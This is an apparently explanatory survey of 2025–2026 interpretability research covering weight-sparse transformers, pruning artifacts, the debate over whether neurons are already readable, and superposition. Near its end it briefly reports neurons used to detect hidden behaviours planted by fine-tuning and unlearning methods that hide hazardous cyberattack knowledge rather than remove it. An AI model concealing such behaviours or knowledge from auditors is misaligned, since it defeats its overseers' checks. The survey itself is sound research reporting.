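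Like an induction head, this circuit finds the relevant earlier token and copies something from it. The description of this circuit covers the MLP neurons and every individual weight, whereas the description of induction in ordinary models covers only whole heads. The four central components have only 41 edges in the whole network, 9 of them in the circuit, so the researchers think it might be possible to find such a circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

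Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training text. Gao and colleagues also showed that the sparse circuits were necessary: when they switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

### A failure predicted from the circuit

A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head compares the average with a threshold, and an average above the threshold leads to two closing brackets.

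An average is an imperfect way to count. A simple list with one opening bracket in five tokens and a nested list with two in ten both give an average of 1/5. In a very long nested list, the average would fall below the threshold, so Gao and colleagues expected the model to close such lists with a single bracket, and it did. The failures tracked the activation of the channel that carries the average. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list.

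These tests used the complete model as well as the circuit and are much better evidence than a small circuit alone. The description predicted behaviour, including errors, on unusual inputs, so this circuit is legible in the strict sense. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

The published circuits are favourable examples, because Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each. They cleaned up the bracket circuit by hand, removing duplicate parts and strengthening the remaining ones to compensate. The channels in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts omitted from the description have another 1,217, so the circuit would be hard to find without a task in mind. They have only partly explained the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or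 a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

At a fixed size, a model with fewer connections is easier to interpret but predicts text less well. Making the model larger improves both interpretability and prediction, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers don't expect models of this kind ever to match the most capable models.

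### Can pruning invent a circuit?

In February 2026, Drori published a replication that cast doubt on the pruning step. Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and confirmed that their circuits looked interpretable and were usually smaller than an ordinary model's. Turner and colleagues cite this work as a warning that a small, readable circuit can still be unfaithful to the model.

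Drori also tested the pruning procedure on a nonsensical version of a pronoun task. In the sensible version, the model reads a sentence beginning "when Rita" or "when Leo" and has to continue with "she" or "he". Drori changed the required answers to "when" for women and "is" for men. There is no reason for a model trained on ordinary stories to contain a mechanism for this, yet the procedure found about 30 nodes that gave the required answer more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version.

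This is possible because switching off a node changes what later nodes receive. A search over thousands of switches can find a combination that happens to make the remaining nodes produce the desired output, even if the complete model never combines them that way. Drori found signs of this in circuits for sensible tasks too. One head attended from the end of the sentence to the name in the complete model, but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. Some nodes also responded to different things after pruning, including one that was active on men's names in the complete model and on women's names in the circuit.

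Another test checked whether circuits generalise the way the complete model does. In sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the correct next word is "her", for Rita. If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can also get the answer by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Drori pruned the model on such sentences 100 times, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when both people had the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have been using something better than the shortcut.

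Normalisation also makes small circuits easier to find, because it magnifies whatever remains when most nodes are off. The same effect accounts for part of self-repair. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the scaling isn't a complete remedy.

The objection applies less directly to the OpenAI circuits than these results may suggest, because Drori mostly set inactive nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori acknowledged that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have had around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had written that their circuits didn't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. Drori concluded that the pruning procedure is flawed, but left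 open whether training with few connections is a good idea.

The bracket result has the strongest support because the prediction came true in the complete model, which was not pruned. The quotation-mark circuit has weaker support. Switching off its nodes ruins the model's performance on the task, so the model needs them, but this doesn't prove that they work together in the model exactly as they do in the circuit. The sixteenfold difference in size is the least secure result because both sizes came from the pruning procedure. A flaw in that procedure could distort the ratio if it affected sparse and ordinary models unequally.

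In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found that removing weights from a trained model does not always make its circuits smaller. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image-recognition transformers and looked for the circuit used to recognise each of 100 kinds of object. When normalisation could magnify the remaining nodes without limit, circuits from the ordinary models and from those with 70% of weights removed lost much more accuracy than circuits from those with 90% removed. When this magnification was limited and the circuits matched their models equally well, the circuits from models with weights removed had slightly more nodes than the ordinary model's circuits, which contained 15% of all nodes on average.

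Zhang's circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because the models had fewer weights everywhere. This suggests being cautious about measuring simplicity by counting edges, as Gao and colleagues did. It doesn't refute their result, because they limited the connections during training, when a model can still adapt to the limit. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, though the difference on the third was less consistent.

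### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. Instead of pruning the model, they set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. Each rule is a small program that outputs yes or no for every token. For one weight, the rule is that the current token is "import" or "from".

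To check a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule says yes. If the rule is good, this should restore nearly all the lost performance. They then did the reverse and kept the weight only where the rule says no, which should restore almost nothing. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

where recovery is the share of the loss increase undone in the first case and inverse is the share undone in the second. If a rule has a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.2, its score is 0.8. A weight passes at 0.75, provided that the rule says yes on no more than half of all tokens. Without this last condition, a rule that always says yes would get a perfect score.

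The researchers tried up to 100 rules for each weight, so some could fit by luck. They therefore tested the best rule on text that had played no part in choosing it, first on one new sample and then on ten. The share of nonzero weights that passed was:

| Model | One new sample | Reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from OpenAI, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
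| Drori's ordinary model, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. By the stricter measure, the share of describable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model. Summaries of this work give different figures, partly because they use different standards. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another abstract for the study, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for ordinary ones. These figures match the test on one new sample. The main paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models.

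Examining single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's overall activity doesn't show. One neuron in the OpenAI model seems to detect digits, and its nine input weights have separate roles, such as responding to numbers with one, two or three digits. A weight in the quotation-mark circuit matters only inside an open string. A rule based only on the current token failed completely (scoring −0.98), but one that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

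These results support the claim that limiting connections makes the parts of a model easier to describe, and they do not rely on circuits that might be artifacts of pruning. But even in the better model, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the zeros need no explanation, so most parameters in a sparse model are accounted for. This is true but not very informative, since adding more zeros would raise the share of parameters accounted for without explaining anything.

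Some of the failures may come from the method, because the rules can test nearby tokens but can't easily express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even the rules that pass only describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. A rule might show that a weight matters at "import", for example, but not how it affects the prediction of the next token.

### Cheaper routes to few connections

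In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In its own summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI suggested two ways to reduce the computation this takes: extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models, or finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability.

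Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represents the type of quotation mark from double to single. Translating this change into the ordinary model made it much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. The bridges show that some features correspond, but two examples are too few to establish that the models compute in the same way.

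Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary model's weights and don't train a second model. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain mostly zeros. For an input vector h, the result is

hW ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + z₃b₃ + …

Each z is a number read from a few entries of h, and each b writes to a few entries of the output. Each term therefore has few connections, and researchers can switch it off separately. Yan and colleagues' circuits usually needed fewer connections than circuits from transcoders that preserved the model's behaviour equally well, and their method used less than 1% as much data.

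They applied it to models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but in the larger models they replaced only one matrix at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices together only in GPT-2 small, and then had to adjust the remaining weights to stop errors from accumulating. They rank units by their estimated effect on the task instead of searching over combinations of switches, which leaves less room to produce a circuit that isn't in the model. But they mainly measured circuit size, and finding smaller circuits doesn't show that those circuits give correct predictions on new inputs.

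Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each MLP layer in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing. According to their fitted formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the same loss. They trained only small models on children's stories, so it isn't known whether this ratio holds for larger ones.

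Because the neurons in this model are mostly readable, other methods can be tested against them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each method the right number of features and of active features. The average cosine similarity between each real neuron and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder's output directions and 0.47 for the autoencoder's. The transcoder was clearly better, but even under these favourable conditions it recovered the real neurons only approximately.

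They also trained an ordinary, much narrower MLP layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the narrow layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This shows that compressing readable units into fewer neurons can produce polysemantic neurons. It doesn't settle whether neurons in ordinary language models became polysemantic for the same reason, because those models never had a wide, readable layer to compress.

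## Single neurons re-examined: the 2026 dispute over whether networks are tangled

Researchers build sparse autoencoders and models with few connections because the neurons of ordinary language models seem unreadable. Two results from 2023 did much to spread that view. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* examined a small one-layer model, in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web server requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 on an interpretability scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated study at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

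Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI study, has since changed his mind. In October 2026, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that most neurons can be understood as they are, and that researchers, including him, misread the best-known evidence for superposition. If he is right, researchers can study a network directly, without first training a second network to untangle it.

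### The evidence from an image model

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in it that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of those neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This circuit introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition.

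Cammarata now reports that no later neuron takes that combination as input. It therefore can't be a way of storing the car, and he considers it ordinary generalisation. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay "We were looking at it wrong".

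His other evidence comes from retraining the network. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and the training data but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He concludes that the old architecture had made its later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was.

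He also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a more direct test of superposition, because the toy networks that demonstrated it packed unrelated features together when they were too small to represent each one separately. Neurons in the small versions of InceptionV1 instead covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific kinds.

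These results come from a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A language model has to represent far more things, so it may be under more pressure to share neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also gives contrary evidence from the same network. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve detectors that do not show up in any single neuron, filling gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. The missing detectors may not be a serious problem for Cammarata, since a curve at an in-between angle could activate two neighbouring curve neurons without any neuron responding to unrelated things. But they show that a list of neurons can leave out features the network represents.

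*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image model, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old architecture too.

Even if he is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemantic neurons as the same thing. An MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear function. The interference weights in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model are evidence of this kind of overlap, and some of them don't involve MLP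 neurons.

### One main job, with offshoots

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

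A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is strongly negative. With g = 3, the activation is 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. With g = −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either u. The neuron therefore pushes the stream towards its output vector w when the activation is positive and away from it when the activation is negative.

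Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even then the two jobs could be unrelated. Unrelated jobs at opposite poles are less of a problem than unrelated jobs at the same pole, because later parts of the model can respond differently to the two signs.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's new functions develop from its old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things. Under superposition, the combination would be arbitrary, since features share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other.

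The two explanations make different predictions about how a neuron develops, so watching a neuron during training is a good way to compare them. A finished neuron is weaker evidence, because a determined observer can probably find a link between almost any two things. Researchers could measure how often such links appear by chance by trying to link random pairs of jobs from different neurons.

### How the count depends on the threshold

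Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too precisely, because it depends on several choices. One is how far down to go into a neuron's weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is active on 1,000 tokens. Its activation is between 8 and 10 on 20 tokens about the Titanic, between 2 and 4 on 180 tokens about other voyages, and below 1 on 800 tokens about the technology. What it seems to do then depends on which tokens a researcher looks at:

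| Activations included | Titanic | Other voyages | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the maximum | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongest 10% | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 180 | 800 |

This neuron responds to the Titanic if we count only activations above half its maximum, but the larger set of its strongest 10% of activations is mainly about other voyages. Cammarata says that including weak activations usually adds related subjects and rarely makes a neuron illegible.

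How tangled a neuron looks also depends on the tool used to examine it. Some of the real Titanic neuron's activity seemed unrelated because the tool used only the text before each token, so it missed that the next word was "boat". Researchers also have to decide what counts as one job, such as whether responding to similar idioms in two languages is one job or two. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that, when he considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That standard is easier to meet than having one main job, because a neuron with several related jobs also meets it.

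The 2023 results came from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% does not measure how much cleaner models have become. Applying the new tools to the old models would help separate improvements in the models from improvements in the methods.

### Testing the descriptions

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Its first author, Curt Tigges, had earlier led the work on how circuits change over training. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

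They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. In a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that increase would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which helps justify Cammarata's focus on strong activations.

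For each strong activation, they then traced which earlier neurons had caused it and how later neurons used it, and they grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal importance. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Grouping activations this way changes the question somewhat, because the older definition of polysemanticity concerns the inputs that activate a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of those inputs as secondary. Two unlike texts belong to one mode if they activate a neuron through the same mechanism and with the same effect. This is reasonable for explaining a computation, but a neuron with few modes may still respond to many topics. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

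Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

| Test | Result | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token | 73% of the damage from ablation recovered | The most damage that could be restored |
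| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than in any existing text searched | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first test is easy because it uses random text for comparison. A judge can distinguish passages about Colorado from random passages without knowing whether the neuron also fires for Utah. The figure is also a poor guide to neurons that rarely fire in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not it fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, and wrongly pick out about 5,000 others.

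Simulation is more demanding because it checks whether the description can replace the neuron. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that increase could be reversed, a score of 73% would mean reversing 0.058. The result applies to strong activations, where the descriptions are most accurate. The writing test shows that the agents had found something that drives the neuron, because it goes beyond the kinds of text in the corpus. It can't show that they had found everything, since a text about Colorado might activate the neuron very strongly even if no one had noticed the tornadoes.

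### A smaller share but a larger number

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rises steeply. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which use every MLP neuron for every token:

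| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The falling share suggests that neurons are selective, but the number of neurons matters more for explaining a prediction completely, and 286,000 is a lot to describe for one token. If 3% of them resisted description, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, about 8,600 neurons would remain unexplained for every token.

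inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure leaves something out. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the Qwen model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. This is still a small share, so the correction weakens the claim of sparsity without overturning it.

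Much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models comes from sorting the text beforehand. The neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but mainly when inneratom-ai looked just at the tokens the router had sent to them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. This may not hold for the model in the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. So far, inneratom-ai hasn't tested it there, and a study of the 90% claim itself is still to come.

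### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap's study, which appeared on 23 November, looks at what a neuron contributes rather than which inputs activate it. A neuron that fires on many unrelated inputs may still contribute the same thing each time, as their "John" neuron does for a password cracker and for a Gospel. In that case, listing the inputs makes the neuron look more confusing than it is.

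To read what a neuron contributes, Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the J-lens. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, it starts from a simple measurement, in which researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer moves. Averaging this over many prompts and positions gives a matrix J for that layer. If U is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, then for a neuron with output vector w the scores

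U J w

show which tokens the neuron typically makes more or less likely. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds −w and all the scores change sign. The "John" neuron promotes "John" this way, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, not cases, so the two figures measure different things. A neuron could add only one concept in nearly every case and still serve different functions at different times.

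The J-lens also describes everything in terms of tokens. A neuron that helps track how many characters are left in a line would contribute a quantity with no obvious word for it, so the lens might miss that contribution. The 1% figure is therefore most reliable for neurons that make particular words more likely.

Shone and Dunlap's other new finding is that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This answers the objection that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer. If it did, researchers would need a new dictionary for every layer and would struggle to relate a neuron in layer 5 to one in layer 25. The finding lets them compare neurons that are far apart in the model, though the comparison may fail for some layers.

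### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the groundwork for treating neurons as units of circuits predates the essay. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, a research lab, showed that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful, and inneratom-ai credits this work as foundational. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. This removed one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, which was that a few features could explain what would otherwise take many neurons.

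Arora and colleagues also built a method for tracing circuits neuron by neuron. It estimates each neuron's influence from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron circuit doesn't need the error terms that a transcoder-based graph does, because an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write (plus a constant in some models). The method also uses no second network that could learn to produce the right output by the wrong method, as Olah's toy transcoder did.

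Attribution graphs built from neurons still don't explain why an attention head attends where it does. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons can also vary a lot from one prompt to another.

### Whether the descriptions add up

The critics mostly dispute how much clean neurons would help. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

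Nanda's reaction fits the direction his team had already taken. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. For that work, a better unit of description matters only if it helps solve one of those problems.

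Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict, because they refer to different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a function that can be described, while Hilton's figure is about how much of the model's working anyone understands, for which there is no agreed measure. Someone could describe what every neuron does and still not understand how the neurons together produce the model's output.

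In arithmetic, accurate descriptions of individual neurons can still fail to explain a model's behavior. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important arithmetic neurons in language models to simple rules, but the rules didn't explain the models' mistakes. For small networks that learned modular addition, Yip and colleagues knew each neuron's frequency and phase, so they could calculate what hundreds of neurons would produce together. A description such as "fires on results between 150 and 180" is true and useful, but too vague for such a calculation.

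The Goodfire simulations are a step towards descriptions of the second kind, because they predict how strongly a neuron fires. However, the 73% figure measures how well a description repairs the damage from ablating one neuron. Replacing every neuron with its simulation at once would be a much harder test, because each layer would receive the errors of all earlier layers. Yan and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small together. If a model still worked with all its neurons simulated, that would be strong evidence that the descriptions capture most of what it does.

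An accurate description of every neuron could still be longer than necessary. The character count in Claude Haiku 3.5 is easier to describe as a position on a curve than as the activity of ten features, and the same could be true of quantities that many neurons represent together. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He also says that some people have taken his claims too far and that the essay doesn't offer a full solution.

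The texts that researchers use also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) praised the Goodfire work but asked for tests on less familiar material, including patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The user also suggested checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This would be a good test of the Colorado neuron. Anyone who reads a passage about Denver can guess that the model is representing Colorado, so a description of the neuron is useful only if it predicts something less obvious.

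Some uses of neurons don't require a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they contribute, then used them without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to a model.

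Shone and Dunlap then used neurons to study "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They examined public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped explain how they hid it.

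## Which explanations of the difference fit the cases

If people can read most neurons as they are, as Cammarata argues, then unreadable neurons cannot be the main reason why some circuits resist explanation. Researchers have proposed at least seven reasons:

- Some tasks have a short exact rule and others have none.
- Attention heads are easier to read than MLP layers.
- Many circuits share limited room.
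- Training rewards accurate predictions and puts little pressure on a network to be tidy.
- Several mechanisms do the same job.
- Researchers describe the circuit in the wrong units.
- Researchers pick easy tasks and narrow prompts, or use tools that produce a neat picture of anything.

These are hard to tell apart because they often occur together. Fact recall, for instance, has no short rule, depends on MLP layers, and shares those layers with a great many other facts, so any of three reasons could account for its difficulty. The table sets the main cases against the reasons:

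| Case | Understood? | Short rule? | Mostly attention? | Model does other tasks? | Special pressure to be simple? | Overlapping or spare parts? | Simpler in other units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | not needed |
| Modular addition, small network | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Addition, language models | partly | yes | no | yes | no | yes | partly |
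| Choosing a name, GPT-2 | in outline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | not known |
| Looking up an athlete's sport | no | no | no | yes | no | probably | none found |
| Line breaks, Claude Haiku 3.5 | mostly | yes | yes | yes | no | little sign | yes |
| Brackets, sparse model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | some | not needed |

The choice of easy cases has no column, because it affects which rows are in the table at all.

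No single column matches the understanding column. Copying and choosing a name have the same entries in the five columns from "short rule" to "spare parts", although researchers understand copying much better. Seven cases are also too few to separate seven reasons by counting matches. Comparisons that change one factor and keep the others fixed are more informative, and several now exist.

### A short rule helps but is not enough

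The closest thing to a direct test of the first reason comes from small networks that take a pair of integers as input. Researchers found a formula for what the network does when the answers followed modular addition, but the Google DeepMind team could not interpret small MLPs trained on random labels, even with as much data as they wanted. The comparison is imperfect because the architectures differed and several groups worked on addition, but it is better evidence than the contrast between copying and fact recall, which differ in almost every way.

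A task with a short rule can still have a messy circuit. Addition in language models and the name task are examples, but the models that perform them also do many other things. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a purer example in small networks trained only on parity tasks. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

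Each input had 18 task bits in six groups of three, and six control bits that selected which groups to use. If the control bits selected one group, the answer was the parity of its three bits. If they selected three groups, it was the parity of all nine. For example, the groups 101, 100 and 111 have the parities 0, 1 and 1. Together they contain six ones, so their joint parity is 0. The networks learned one family of tasks on the first three groups and another on the last three.

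The two families have no task bits in common, so a network could use separate neurons for each, but the trained networks were densely connected, with no obvious structure. Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered least for the first family's nine-bit task, then briefly retrained the network on that task. Even after removing as many neurons as the task could tolerate, they could often still recover some performance on the other family. The overlap between the families varied a lot with the random starting point, and in some networks they separated well.

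This experiment measures whether tasks use separate neurons, not whether a person could describe what those neurons do together. It therefore shows that an exact rule doesn't guarantee separate circuits, but not that the circuits are tangled.

### Attention and MLP layers

All four cases that rely mostly on attention are understood at least in outline, compared with one of the three that rely on MLP layers. The clock and pizza networks suggest that this correlation overstates the difference. Zhong and colleagues kept the task the same but held the attention fixed, so the MLP layer had to do all the nonlinear computation. This made the circuit harder to explain, but Yip and colleagues explained the layer's neurons in a further study.

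The advantage of attention heads also depends partly on the method, because heads are easy to follow only once the attention pattern is fixed. This leaves open the harder question of why a head attends where it does. Nearly all the known parts of the name circuit are heads, and its untidiness comes from them.

### How much computation fits in limited room

A network that gave every computation its own neuron would soon run out of neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how computations can share neurons. In its test problem, only a few of many features are present at once, and the network must determine for every pair whether both are present. One neuron per pair can do this exactly by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but 1,000 features would then need about half a million neurons.

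In the shared design, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it becomes active when at least two of its features are present. To check one pair, a later part of the network averages all the neurons that read both features. Suppose that three neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2:

| Features present | Neuron reading 1, 2, 5, 9 | Neuron reading 1, 2, 4, 7 | Neuron reading 1, 2, 6, 8 | Average |
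|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Averaging over more neurons shrinks the false reading of 0.33, but each of these neurons is used for six pairs, which may have nothing in common. If every feature starts out with its own input, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on this sharing by counting bits. Specifying which pair each of m′ outputs should check takes roughly log m′ bits per output, or m′ log m′ bits in total, and the weights must hold them all. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if each weight holds a constant number of bits, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 10,000 neurons this would be about 7.5 million features, if the unknown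 constant in the formula were 1. Merely representing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. When very few features are present, the number of dimensions needed for the pair problem varies up to eightfold with the error standard and the neurons' thresholds, in the model from *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

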